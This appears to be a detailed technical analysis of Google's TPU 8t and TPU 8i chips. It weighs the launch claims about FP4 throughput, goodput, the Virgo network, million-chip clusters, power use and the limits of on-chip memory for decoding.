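Google claims that a TPU 8t superpod has nearly three times the computing performance of an Ironwood pod. Dean (2026) compares their FP4 performance as 121 and 42.5 exaFLOPS, a ratio of 2.85. This is defensible because Ironwood runs FP4 calculations at its FP8 speed, but 42.5 exaFLOPS is Ironwood's FP8 figure, so the comparison includes the switch from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic.

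The ratio has three factors. Native FP4 contributes 2, the other changes to the chip contribute 1.37, and the slightly larger pod contributes 1.04. A developer who trains in FP8 on both machines gets only the last two:

| Comparison | TPU 8t superpod, exaFLOPS | Ironwood pod, exaFLOPS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 against FP8 (Google's comparison) | 121 | 42.5 | 2.85 |
| FP8 on both, if TPU 8t runs it at half its FP4 speed | 60.5 | 42.5 | 1.42 |
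| BF16 on both, if TPU 8t runs it at a quarter of its FP4 speed | 30.2 | 21.3 | 1.42 |

The second and third rows assume that speed halves each time the number of bits doubles, because Google's technical post gives no FP8 or BF16 speed for TPU 8t. xpu.pub complained in April that Google had withheld these figures. This halving is common in AI chips. Ironwood's BF16 speed is half its FP8 speed, and The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* gives the same ratio between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic for TPU v5p. Google's statement that FP4 doubles the matrix unit's throughput also suggests that FP8 runs at half the FP4 speed.

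One published figure suggests that TPU 8t's FP8 gain over Ironwood could be larger than 1.4 times. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives 11.6 exaFLOPS in FP8 for a full TPU 8i pod of 1,152 chips, or 10.1 petaFLOPS per chip, which is the speed Google lists for TPU 8i in FP4. Either TPU 8i runs both formats equally fast or one of the labels is wrong. If TPU 8t also ran both equally fast, its FP8 gain would be the full 2.85 times, but then native FP4 wouldn't double throughput. About 1.4 times is the better estimate until Google publishes TPU 8t's FP8 speed.

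### When training can use FP4

In the usual version of FP4, with two exponent bits and one fraction bit, the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A parameter of 2.4 rounds to 2, an error of 17%. Shared scaling factors multiply these values to suit each group of numbers, but they don't add more values in between.

FP4 is harder to use for training than for inference. A training step might change a parameter from 1 to 1.001, and if the only copy were in FP4, rounding would turn it back into 1 every time. The software therefore keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, as StorageReview notes. It adds the small changes to that copy and makes a new FP4 version for the next round of multiplication. FP4 therefore speeds up the arithmetic but doesn't shrink everything a training job has to store.

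Gradients are another difficulty because they vary widely in size and many are tiny, so a narrow format can round a large share of them to zero. Rounding errors in one training step also affect the parameters used in every later step, whereas a finished model's parameters stay fixed during use.

Four-bit training works in some cases. Nvidia researchers reported in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) that they trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, largely in Nvidia's own 4-bit format, with results close to those of an FP8 run. They kept some layers in a wider format and used special rounding and scaling methods for the rest. This supports using FP4 for most of the matrix multiplication in a model of that size, but it doesn't establish that Google's version works as well or that the method works for models a hundred times larger.

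Gupta and Mugazambi claim that TPU 8t's FP4 maintains accuracy for large models, but their post includes no training results to support this. xpu.pub noted at the launch that developers use FP4 less often for training than for inference. At Hot Chips, Google's engineers discussed mixed-precision training, which uses FP4 for some steps and wider formats for others.

The share of the work that runs in FP4 decides how much of Google's claimed gain a customer gets. Assume that FP8 runs at half speed and that everything not in FP4 runs in FP8. Compared with an Ironwood pod running entirely in FP8, the peak gain is then:

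| Share of the arithmetic in FP4 | Gain over an Ironwood pod |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 times |
| One third | 1.7 times |
| Half | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 2.4 times |
| All | 2.85 times |

A developer who used FP4 only in the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, would do roughly one third of the training arithmetic in FP4, since the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic. Any steps in BF16 would lower these figures further.

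### Direct paths to the network and to storage

ICI traffic between chips in a superpod never passes through the host computer. Previously, data from another superpod or from storage arrived in the host's memory first, and the host then copied it into the TPU's HBM. This used the host's memory twice and added delay.

TPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access) lets a network card read and write the TPU 8t's HBM directly, without involving the host processor. Nvidia has offered the same function on its GPUs for years. Google's version matters mostly for jobs that span several superpods, which the Virgo Network connects.

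TPUDirect Storage moves files directly between HBM and Managed Lustre, Google's parallel file system, which spreads each file over many storage servers and delivers up to 10 TB per second in total. Gupta and Mugazambi say the direct path doubles the bandwidth of large transfers and claim that storage access overall is ten times as fast as on Ironwood. If so, most of the tenfold gain would come from the faster file system.

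Google presents this mainly as a way to keep the chips supplied with training data, including datasets of a hundred petabytes. Reading 100 petabytes once over a 90-day run requires an average of only 13 GB per second, about a thousandth of what the file system can deliver. Text datasets are much smaller. At four bytes per token, 10 trillion tokens take up 40 TB, which the system could read in four seconds.

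Checkpoints are a better reason for the speed, because thousands of chips save or load them at once. Training software commonly stores three 32-bit numbers per parameter, the parameter itself and two running averages of its gradients. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is therefore 12 TB, which takes 1.2 seconds to write at 10 TB per second and 12 seconds at a tenth of that speed. StorageReview writes that checkpoints can reach hundreds of terabytes. A 300 TB checkpoint would take 30 seconds at the faster speed and five minutes at the slower one.

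The host still runs the control software and starts work on the chips. Google switched the hosts to its Axion processors partly to prevent small delays. In a synchronised step, every chip waits for the slowest one, so a brief pause on one host can hold up all 9,600 chips.

### Goodput and failed chips

Goodput is the share of time that a cluster spends on useful training. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists data delays, hardware resets and checkpointing among the things that reduce it. Vahdat writes that Google designed TPU 8t to target more than 97% goodput, but Google gives no measured value in its launch posts.

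A 90-day run loses 2.7 days at 97% goodput and 9 days at 90%. At 90%, a cluster would need about 10,350 chips to do as much useful work as 9,600 chips at 97%.

Reaching 97% on so many chips requires fast recovery. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average, which is an assumed but plausible rate. A superpod would then have a failure about every four and a half hours, and the delays from each failure could take up only 3% of that interval, or a little over eight minutes. If the job saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, a failure loses five minutes of work on average. That leaves about three minutes to detect the fault, bring in a spare, load the checkpoint and restart.

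Saving more often reduces the work lost to a failure but takes time. If training pauses for each save, writing the 12 TB checkpoint every ten minutes takes up 0.2% of the time at the new storage speed and 2% at a tenth of that speed. At the slower speed, saving alone would use up most of the 3%, even without any failures. Software can avoid part of this delay by saving while training continues.

The time a job can lose to each failure shrinks as the cluster grows. With ten times as many chips and the same failure rate per chip, it would be less than a minute, unless the job could keep the rest of the cluster working during the repair.

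Google's engineers said at Hot Chips that they design on the assumption that chips will be flaky. Several systems look for faults and respond to them:

- Monitoring software collects measurements from tens of thousands of chips in real time. It can pick out a chip that has stopped or, less obviously, one that has become slow and is holding up the others.
- Each chip tests its own circuits during idle cycles, a new feature in this generation. A damaged circuit may return wrong numbers without stopping the job, so waiting for a crash would miss it.
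- If an ICI link fails, the network can send data around it without interrupting the job.
- If a chip fails, the optical switches replace it without human intervention, and the job restarts from its checkpoint.

Link failures are therefore cheaper than chip failures, because the job carries on with somewhat less bandwidth and repeats no work.

Goodput measures the share of time spent training, regardless of speed, so a goodput of 97% doesn't mean that the chips run at 97% of their peak speed. If a job reached 60% of peak while it was running, as Google's large language model did on TPU v4, 97% goodput would bring the average over the whole run to 58%. For a full superpod in FP4, that would be about 70 exaFLOPS, compared with a peak of 121.

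### Performance per dollar

Google says the TPU 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar, though some coverage of the launch gave the figure as 2.8. Both figures are close to the ratios of peak speed, which are 2.73 for a TPU 8t chip against an Ironwood chip and 2.85 for a superpod against an Ironwood pod. Google doesn't explain how it calculated either performance-per-dollar figure, so the match may be a coincidence.

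If the claim rests on peak speed, it implies that a TPU 8t costs about the same as an Ironwood chip and that the training job runs in FP4. A customer who trained in FP8 would then get about 1.4 times the performance per dollar. If Google measured real training jobs with mixed formats, better use of the vector unit, network and storage could make up part of the difference. "Up to" also means that 2.7 is the best case.

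As of mid-November 2026, customers couldn't check the claim because Google Cloud still listed TPU 8t as "coming soon" and linked to prices only for Ironwood and Trillium.

### Power, cooling and the use of AI in the design

Google claims up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt for both TPU 8t and TPU 8i. Vahdat writes that both electricity and chip supply now limit data centres. Doubling performance per watt doubles the computing a data centre can do with a fixed power supply.

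The launch posts don't give either chip's power, but their claims allow an estimate. If the comparison uses peak speeds, with FP4 on the new chips and FP8 on Ironwood, TPU 8t is 2.73 times as fast as Ironwood and needs about 1.37 times the power, while TPU 8i is 2.19 times as fast and needs about 1.1 times the power. On these figures, a site with a fixed power supply would hold about a quarter fewer TPU 8t chips than Ironwood chips, but have twice the peak performance. An earlier xpu.pub article estimated that Ironwood needs about as much power as Nvidia's Blackwell.

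ServeTheHome links TPU 8t's twofold gain to efficient mixed-precision training, so Google may have measured a training job instead of comparing peak speeds. If so, the estimate of the chip's power would change. Either way, lower-precision number formats probably account for much of the gain.

Dean put TPU 8t at about 60 times the performance per watt of TPU v2, which dates from 2017. Part of that gain may also come from a change in number format. If he compared FP4 on TPU 8t with BF16 on TPU v2, the format accounts for a factor of about four and the other improvements for a factor of about 15.

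Some of the saving comes from outside the arithmetic circuits. Google puts the network connections in the same package as the processor, which shortens the path data travels, and adjusts the power draw to demand from moment to moment. Vahdat also claims that Google's data centres deliver six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier. That figure includes changes to chips, software and buildings, so it shouldn't be added to the twofold gain of the new chips.

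Both chips use Google's fourth-generation liquid cooling, which can remove more heat from a densely packed rack than air can. On TPU 8t trays, the liquid also cools the optical parts that connect the chips to the fibres. Google cooled those parts with air in earlier generations.

Cooling affects reliability as well as speed. At Hot Chips, Google's engineers cited the Arrhenius equation, which relates the rate of a chemical reaction to temperature. By their rule of thumb, chips wear out about twice as fast for every 10 to 15 °C rise in temperature. Running a chip 20 °C cooler would slow the wear by a factor of 2.5 to 4. In a job that uses thousands of chips, that could reduce failures from several a day to one or two, so cooling also helps meet the goodput target.

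Google also used AI models to help design the chips. According to ServeTheHome, this reduced TPU 8t's power consumption and saved area in parts of both chips, which made room for more computing circuits. ServeTheHome gives no figures for either saving, so it's unclear how much of the 1.37-fold speed gain, or of the improvement in performance per watt, came from this work.

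## Virgo Network and the claim of million-TPU clusters

The largest training runs need more chips than one superpod holds. Virgo Network, a data-centre network built for AI chips that Google introduced with TPU 8t, connects superpods. Google says its software can then join more than a million TPUs into one cluster. Some reports of the launch attributed that scale to the Virgo fabric itself, including one by Tom's Hardware, which also gave the fabric's bandwidth as 47 petabytes per second. Google's figure is 47 petabits per second, an eighth as much.

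| | Chips | What joins them | Peak, exaFLOPS in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superpod | 9,600 | ICI links from chip to chip | 121 |
| One Virgo fabric | 134,400 | Two layers of switches | 1,693 |
| Million-chip cluster | 1,000,000 | Longer links between fabrics, with JAX and Pathways software | 12,600 |

A fabric is a network of switches through which any connected device can reach any other. Google usually gives the size of a Virgo fabric as 134,000 chips. The exact number is 134,400, or 14 superpods of 9,600 chips each, according to SemiAnalysis posts collected in PulseAugur's *Google unveils TPUv8t and Virgo network architecture*. At 12.6 petaFLOPS per chip, that makes 1,693 exaFLOPS, which Google rounds to 1,700. A million-chip cluster would need 105 superpods and at least eight fabrics.

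### Google's two wordings

Google described the million-chip cluster in two ways on the same day. Vahdat promised near-linear scaling for up to a million chips in a "single logical cluster", meaning that software lets a programmer treat the chips as one machine, wherever they are. This wording commits Google to a level of performance but doesn't specify the physical network.

Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google can now scale to more than a million TPUs in a "single training cluster". This number is slightly larger, and the wording means the chips must be able to train together. The claim is weaker on speed, because they claim near-linear scaling only for one Virgo fabric. They also write "TPU chips", which could include older generations.

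Neither wording says that Google has built such a cluster or that all of its chips would work on one model. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure*, come closest to the single-model claim, saying that a million chips could cut training from months to weeks. They also distinguish the two scales most clearly, with 134,000 TPUs in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. Enns (2026), in *What’s new with the Cross-Cloud Network at Next ‘26*, adds that Pathways and JAX connect several Virgo fabrics to reach the larger number.

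According to Converge Digest, Google made a smaller claim at the launch of Ironwood in 2025, that Pathways could scale work across hundreds of thousands of chips. Vahdat and Lohmeyer give almost the same figure for Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs on Virgo as for TPUs, with 80,000 in one data centre and exactly twelve times as many, 960,000, across sites.

### How Virgo works

Earlier TPUs sent traffic between pods over Google's general data-centre network, as ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips. That network, Jupiter, also carries all other traffic in the building. Training traffic is unusual because thousands of chips finish a calculation and start sending data at the same moment. The resulting bursts last milliseconds or less and can fill the links.

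*Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes a separate network for this traffic. Jupiter still connects the racks to storage and ordinary servers, and links sites for very large runs. Google can therefore upgrade either network without disturbing the other, and bursts of storage traffic don't compete with gradients for links.

Virgo has two layers of switches. Chips connect to the first layer, and every first-layer switch connects to the second. A message between distant chips passes through at most three switches, one in the first layer, one in the second, and another in the first. A third layer would raise the maximum to five.

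A network with only two layers needs switches with many ports. If each switch has k ports, a first-layer switch uses half of them to connect k/2 chips and the other half to connect to the second layer. Each second-layer switch can connect to k first-layer switches, so the network can connect k²/2 chips. With 64 ports per switch, that is only 2,048 chips. For 134,400 chips, each switch needs about 520 ports.

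Splitting a switch's fast ports into slower ones gives it more ports. SemiAnalysis writes that Google divides its 400- and 800-gigabit connections into lanes of 100 gigabits per second. A switch with 64 ports of 800 gigabits then acts as one with 512 ports of 100 gigabits, which is close to the number required.

A single 100-gigabit lane would be too slow for a chip, so Virgo has several planes. Each plane is a complete two-layer network with its own control system, and every chip connects to all of them. Siman-Tov and Singh don't give the number of planes, but if there were four and one failed, every chip would keep three quarters of its bandwidth and the job would continue.

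Google also calls Virgo non-blocking, meaning that if chips pair off in any arrangement, every pair can communicate at full speed at once. StorageReview explains that ordinary data-centre networks save money by giving the upper layers less capacity than the lower ones, because their users rarely all send at the same time. Chips in a training job, however, do all send at the same time. Even in a non-blocking network, when many chips send to the same receiver, the receiver's own link limits the speed.

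The 47 petabits per second is bisection bandwidth, the capacity between two halves of the network. Divided among 134,400 chips, it comes to about 350 gigabits (44 gigabytes) per second per chip. This assumes that Google counts traffic in both directions; if it counts only one, each chip gets twice as much. A TPU 8t can send 9,600 gigabits per second over its ICI links, about 27 times its share of Virgo's bandwidth.

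Google says Virgo gives each chip up to four times the bandwidth of the previous generation's network and has 40% lower latency. The latency figure is for an unloaded network, so it doesn't show how long messages take during a burst of traffic.

Google's posts differ slightly on how far a Virgo fabric extends. Vahdat and Lohmeyer place a fabric within one data centre, but a month later Koley and Singh (2026) wrote in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that Virgo can extend across several. Siman-Tov and Singh describe treating a campus as one computer, so the most likely explanation is that a fabric can cover neighbouring buildings, while Jupiter and Google's wide-area network connect distant campuses.

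### Dividing a training job among superpods

Developers have four main ways to divide training, and they usually combine them.

| Method | What each chip or group holds | What they exchange | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model, with its own share of the text | Gradients, once per step | ICI, then Virgo between superpods |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every matrix | Partial results, several times per layer | ICI |
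| Pipeline parallelism | A few successive layers | The output of the last layer held | ICI, or Virgo if necessary |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens, to the experts and back, in each MoE layer | ICI |

An example shows why only some of this traffic can leave the superpod. If a model has a trillion parameters in 100 layers and each superpod processes a million tokens per step, each superpod must perform 6 × 10^18 operations per step, at six operations per parameter per token. A superpod running at half its FP4 peak finishes in about 0.1 seconds.

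With data parallelism between superpods, the gradients total 2 TB at two bytes each. To sum them with the usual ring method, each superpod must send nearly 4 TB. That is about 420 MB for each of its 9,600 chips, which takes 10 milliseconds over Virgo. The chips can send much of this during the backward pass, as each layer's gradients become ready. At a quarter of the bandwidth, the exchange would take almost 40 milliseconds and be much harder to overlap with the backward pass.

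If groups of eight chips also share each matrix, each group has to combine its partial results about 400 times per step. In a model of this size, a token's data in each layer is a list of about 29,000 numbers, and each chip sends about 33 GB per step. ICI could carry that in about 30 milliseconds at best, but Virgo would need about 0.8 seconds, eight times as long as the arithmetic. Expert parallelism has the same problem because its exchanges also occur inside the layers.

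Pipeline parallelism sends the least data. If the model's layers were split between two superpods, each chip would send only about 6 MB in the forward pass and the same amount in the backward pass. But the later stages are idle at the start of a step, and the earlier ones are idle at the end. With p stages and a batch split into m parts, the chips are idle for (p − 1) / (m + p − 1) of the time, which is 18% for eight stages and 32 parts.

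Google trained the first Gemini models on an earlier generation of TPUs, splitting the model within superpods and using data parallelism between them, according to its 2023 report on the models, which HackerNoon reposted.

### What Pathways does

JAX is Google's library for numerical computing. A developer writes one JAX program and specifies how to divide the data, and the XLA compiler produces the instructions for each chip. Pathways runs these programs across many pods. It allocates the chips, starts work on them and moves data between pods. Google DeepMind developed Pathways, and Google Cloud also offers it to customers.

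Pathways uses a single controller, a Python program that has information about the whole system and coordinates every accelerator. *Gemini 2.5* (Google's Gemini Team, 2025) explains how this makes faults easier to handle. When a slice of chips fails, the controller removes it and continues with the others. This takes tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more if the job has to wait for healthy machines. The job then runs at about 97% of its normal speed until the slice returns.

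The controller also helps find chips that return wrong numbers without crashing. If a step produces suspicious measurements, Pathways immediately repeats it with the same inputs and compares checksums from every device, since a healthy chip gives the same answer twice. This takes a few minutes, whereas on earlier large runs engineers could need many hours to find the faulty machine and then had to repeat all the steps it might have corrupted.

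Pathways can present a million chips to the programmer as one machine, but it doesn't speed up the links between sites, so the programmer still has to divide the work to suit the slowest links.

### What limits near-linear scaling

Scaling is linear if a job with n times as many chips does n times as much work per second. Scaling efficiency is the actual speedup divided by n. If 105 superpods ran a job 95 times as fast as one, the efficiency would be about 90%, which most engineers would call near-linear. Google gives neither an efficiency figure nor the size of the baseline machine.

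Synchronisation is one limit, because the whole cluster can run only as fast as its slowest chip. Koley and Singh say that Google's monitoring detects traffic bursts shorter than a millisecond, which conventional measurements at 30-second intervals usually miss. They also say that Virgo can now locate unresponsive chips.

Distance between sites adds delay that no switch can remove. Light in a fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km. Adding up gradients around a ring of eight sites takes 14 transfers, so if neighbouring sites were 1,000 km apart, the delay would be 70 milliseconds per step even with unlimited bandwidth. Each of the eight fabrics in the example above would also have to send about 3.5 TB to the next, which would require 280 terabits per second to finish within a 0.1-second step. Google doesn't say how much bandwidth it has between sites.

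Larger batches make these costs easier to bear, because the chips do more arithmetic between exchanges. But they teach the model less per token. The gradient from a batch is an estimate, and once the estimate is good, averaging over more text barely improves it. A common approximation is:

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch / batch)

Suppose the critical batch size is 20 million tokens and each superpod contributes a million tokens to the batch. One Virgo fabric then has a batch of 14 million tokens and needs 2.4 times the minimum number of steps. With 105 superpods, the batch is 105 million tokens and training takes 1.2 times the minimum number of steps. The bigger cluster processes 7.5 times as many tokens per second but finishes training only about twice as fast. Tokens per second could therefore scale linearly even if most of the additional chips did little to shorten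 training.

Keeping the batch at 14 million tokens would avoid this waste, but each superpod would then have only 13 milliseconds of arithmetic per step. It would still need about 10 milliseconds to exchange gradients over Virgo, not counting any delay between sites.

Failures also limit scaling. If each chip fails once every five years, a million-chip cluster has a failure every two and a half minutes. Reloading a checkpoint each time would leave little time for training. Even if the controller removed each failed slice in 30 seconds, the whole cluster would be idle for almost a fifth of the time.

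### How much power a million chips need

Power is a major reason for spreading a cluster over several sites. Koley and Singh write that demand for AI computing often exceeds the space and electricity available at one facility, and that data is far easier to move over fibre than electricity is to transmit. Google therefore builds data centres near energy sources and connects them.

Ironwood's power gives a rough estimate of TPU 8t's. Jouppi and colleagues put the rated power of an Ironwood pod at 123 times that of a TPU v2 pod, but the Ironwood pod has far more chips, so the ratio per chip is 3.4. Google rated TPU v2 at 280 watts, so an Ironwood chip would need about 960 watts. If TPU 8t needs 1.37 times as much, as its claimed performance per watt implies, it draws about 1.3 kilowatts.

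A million such chips would draw 1.3 gigawatts, more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. Cooling and other losses might bring the total to 1.4 gigawatts, or to about 1.8 if the pod ratings exclude host processors and network equipment. One Virgo fabric would need roughly 190 to 240 megawatts. A 90-day run on a million chips would use 3 to 4 terawatt-hours. The factor of 1.37 is the least certain step, as it holds only if Google based its efficiency claim on peak speeds.

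### The evidence for the claim

Google has trained models across data centres for several years. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told DCD that the company trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model in 2023, at multiple sites and on multiple clusters within them.

In the best-documented run, Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously on several 8,960-chip TPU v5p pods across more than one data centre. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but the chips still spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the remaining time went to removing and restoring slices, and the other half to rare cases when that process failed. Around 4.5% of the steps were repeats, mostly because engineers had returned to an earlier point in training to fix problems with the model, so the chips spent about 89% of the time on new steps.

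This is good evidence that Google can train one model across sites. But the Gemini Team doesn't say how many pods it used, and a million chips would fill more than 110 such pods. Efficiency also fell with size. Jouppi and colleagues compare the 93% with 97% on a similar measure for Gemini 1.0, which used a smaller system.

For larger clusters, Google has published simulations of a different training method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026). The method divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model, which train independently without waiting for each other. At each step, a central program called the syncer collects the learners' versions of one of the model's 24 pieces, so each piece is collected every 24 steps. The syncer merges these versions, giving more weight to learners that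 have processed more text, and sends the result back. If a learner fails, the syncer continues without it.

They then simulated failures, assuming that each chip has one a year. With 1.2 million chips, something fails every 26 seconds. The simulated goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training, was:

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
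| Synchronous, waits for repairs | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronous, removes failed slices | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Going from 150,000 to 1.2 million chips is an eightfold increase. Counting only the losses from failures, useful work would grow 7.2-fold with the decoupled method using eight learners and 5.3-fold with the synchronous method Google used for Gemini 2.5. Only the decoupled method could reasonably count as near-linear on this measure. One failure per chip per year is a harsh assumption, though. If each chip failed once every five years, a million of them would fail as often as 200,000 do in the simulation, and the synchronous method would achieve about 85%.

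The post *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares 88% with 27%, which overstates the advantage. The 27% is for a system that waits for repairs, and Google's own system already did better than that in 2025.

The method also needs much less bandwidth. For training across eight data centres, Douillard gives a simulated requirement of 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data parallelism. In a real test, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training finished more than 20 times as fast as it would have with conventional synchronisation, because the chips didn't have to wait for data.

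Training independently could make the model worse because the learners' copies diverge between merges. In the tests it made little difference, with average benchmark accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. Quality fell slightly with 16 learners, and Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and more training data to reduce that decline. The experiments used thousands of physical chips. The largest model the team reports training this way had 12 billion parameters, while Google says it designed Virgo for models with trillions. A cluster that treated each of 105 superpods as a learner would also have far more learners than the 16 they tested.

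Google does not say in any of its launch posts which training method would produce near-linear scaling on a million chips. Both methods run on Pathways, but the decoupled one gives each learner and the syncer its own Pathways client, because a single client could become a bottleneck.

StorageReview wrote after the April launch that Google's deployments had not yet reached a million chips. The posts on Virgo and TPU 8t describe no actual training run on the new hardware. In November, *New AI training performance benchmarks for Google TPUs* (Google, 2026) announced ten results in MLPerf Training v6.1, an industry benchmark that times the training of standard models. The results came from Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs.

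## The TPU 8i chip

Google designed TPU 8i, codenamed Zebrafish, around decoding, in which a model produces one new token for each user in a batch. Prefill, which processes the prompt, often runs on separate machines. DeepSeek uses ten times as many machines for decoding as for prefill, according to *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), in which Nvidia researchers study what limits decoding speed.

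### Where the time goes in a decoding step

In each layer of the model, a chip reads its share of the parameters and KV caches from HBM and uses them to process the new tokens. It then exchanges partial results with other chips before the next layer can start. Davies and colleagues put the length of the whole step into one formula:

step time = the larger of (arithmetic time) and (memory time) + waiting time between chips

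The chip can calculate with one block of data while it reads the next, so arithmetic and memory time overlap. Waiting for collective operations adds to this total. The added time is the fixed delay of one collective, multiplied by about three collectives per layer and by the number of layers.

Reading all 288 GB of TPU 8i's HBM once at 8,601 GB per second takes about 33 milliseconds. A chip whose memory is full of parameters and caches can therefore give each user at most 30 tokens per second. Real software is somewhat slower. On Ironwood, the decoding kernels measured by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *FlyWheel* reached 86% to 91% of peak memory bandwidth. At the same percentages, the read would take 37 to 39 milliseconds on TPU 8i. To go faster, an operator has to put less data on each chip by serving fewer users or using more chips.

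Take a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters in 60 layers, of which each token uses 40 billion. In FP4, spread over 64 chips, it takes up 7.8 GB per chip. Each user has a conversation of 10,000 tokens, with a cache of 1.2 GB. If the users between them need every expert, and each collective costs 5 microseconds, the step looks like this:

| Part of the step | 1 user per chip, ms | 64 users per chip, ms |
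|---|---|---|
| Reading parameters | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reading KV caches | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Arithmetic at peak speed (overlaps with reading) | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Waiting for other chips | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.0 | 11.0 |

Arithmetic has little effect on step time whether there are few users or many. With few users, the chip spends nearly half of each step waiting for other chips, while with many users, the caches account for more than 80% of the step.

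The 5-microsecond figure is an assumption. Davies and colleagues assume 1.5 microseconds for groups of more than 16 chips, and conclude that anything much above one microsecond wastes memory bandwidth. Existing software can be far slower. Ibarra and colleagues report that Google's engineers saved about 80 microseconds per layer in tests with DeepSeek-V3 by merging two collectives into one, or about 4.6 milliseconds per step over the model's 58 mixture-of-experts layers.

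### Eight stacks of HBM

TPU 8i has eight HBM stacks, two more than TPU 8t, so it can hold larger caches and read them faster. Ironwood also has eight stacks, but TPU 8i has 50% more capacity and only 17% more bandwidth. Each TPU 8i stack delivers about 1,075 GB per second. Ma and Patterson list maximum speeds of 1,254 GB per second for HBM3E, which Ironwood uses, and 2,048 for HBM4, which arrived in 2026. Google therefore appears to have stayed with HBM3E.

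Most of the gain in reading parameters therefore comes from FP4. TPU 8i can read 17 trillion parameters per second at half a byte each, 2.3 times as many as Ironwood can at one byte each. The caches don't benefit unless the software shrinks them too. At one byte per value, TPU 8i reads them only 17% faster than Ironwood, and reading them takes up most of each step when a chip has many users.

The TPU 8i has 50% more HBM than Ironwood, so Google depends more on memory suppliers for each chip it builds, and gains only if each chip does enough extra work to make up for that. Larry Carvalho, an analyst at RobustCloud, told TechTarget that because memory is scarce, vendors who optimise it can deliver AI at scale without supply-chain trouble, but it is doubtful that this applies to the TPU 8i.

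### Whether the working set fits on the chip

TPU 8i has 384 MB of SRAM, three times as much as Ironwood. Vahdat wrote that this keeps "a model's active working set entirely on-chip" and that Google sized the SRAM for the KV caches of reasoning models in production. Vahdat and Lohmeyer claimed that the chip hosts "massive KV Caches entirely on silicon". Gupta and Mugazambi wrote more cautiously that it can host a larger KV cache on silicon than before.

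The model in the example has 8 heads per layer that store keys and values, with 128 numbers per head and one byte per number. Its cache needs

2 × 60 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 1 byte = 122,880 bytes, or about 123 KB per token.

So the chip's 384 MB of SRAM can hold the cache for about 3,100 tokens, or a few pages of text, if it stores no parameters. Across 1,024 chips the total is 3.2 million tokens, enough for only 32 conversations of 100,000 tokens, or one for every 32 chips. Llama 3 405B, an older open model from Meta, needs about twice as much cache per token. Its cache for one user with 64,000 tokens of context takes up 15.75 GB, according to Davies and colleagues. That would fill the SRAM of more than 40 chips.

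The parameters also need space. In FP4, a trillion parameters need 500 GB, more than the 393 GB of SRAM on all 1,024 chips. A model with 100 billion parameters would fit, using 49 MB per chip and leaving space for about 2,700 tokens on each. The claim therefore holds literally for a fairly small model spread over many chips, with short conversations or few users.

It is also easier to meet with newer types of model. Some layers of Qwen3.5 use linear attention, which compresses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size block of numbers, so only the ordinary attention layers have a cache that grows with the conversation.

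A looser reading is that the SRAM holds whatever the chip is currently working on. In the example, one layer's cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens is about 205 MB, which fits. But the next layer's data then replaces it, and the chip has to fetch it from HBM again for the next token. On this reading, the SRAM is a staging area that doesn't reduce the amount of data the chip reads from HBM, though a bigger one can help keep the reading continuous. Ibarra and colleagues report that in one Ironwood test with a very small model, the software had left almost no SRAM for fetching data ahead of time, and freeing some of it raised decoding throughput by 49%.

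Google's own chip designers ran the most direct test, using an AI system that analyses simulations of future TPUs to compare Ironwood with TPU 8i (Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2026, *Coco*). Tripling the SRAM helped mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 64 experts when answers had to arrive in under two seconds. For these models, the software could choose a batch size at which the experts' parameters just fit into the SRAM, so the chip could keep some there and fetch others early. The paper doesn't give the size of the gain, which came from keeping parameters in SRAM, while Google's launch posts focus on the KV cache. The benefit disappeared with more experts or looser time limits. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer and Qwen3.5 has 512, so both are outside the range that benefits.

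On the day of the launch, Google announced a separate storage system for KV caches, which also suggests that most caches will sit elsewhere. Ibarra and colleagues write that with large models and medium to large batches, even HBM can't hold every user's cache, so the overflow has to go into the host's memory.

Cerebras and Groq built chips that relied on SRAM alone. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew these chips and that both companies had to add external memory. Davies and colleagues found that designs based on DRAM, the kind of memory in HBM, produce more tokens per dollar and per watt than SRAM designs, although SRAM designs can serve a single user faster. TPU 8i's large HBM and modest SRAM are consistent with both findings.

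### Two compute dies, an I/O die and the Collectives Acceleration Engine

Besides the memory, the chip's package contains three dies. Two are compute dies, each with one TensorCore. The third handles input and output, including the ICI links to other chips, and ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips that it also contains the Collectives Acceleration Engine (CAE). The CAE replaces the four SparseCores on Ironwood's compute dies.

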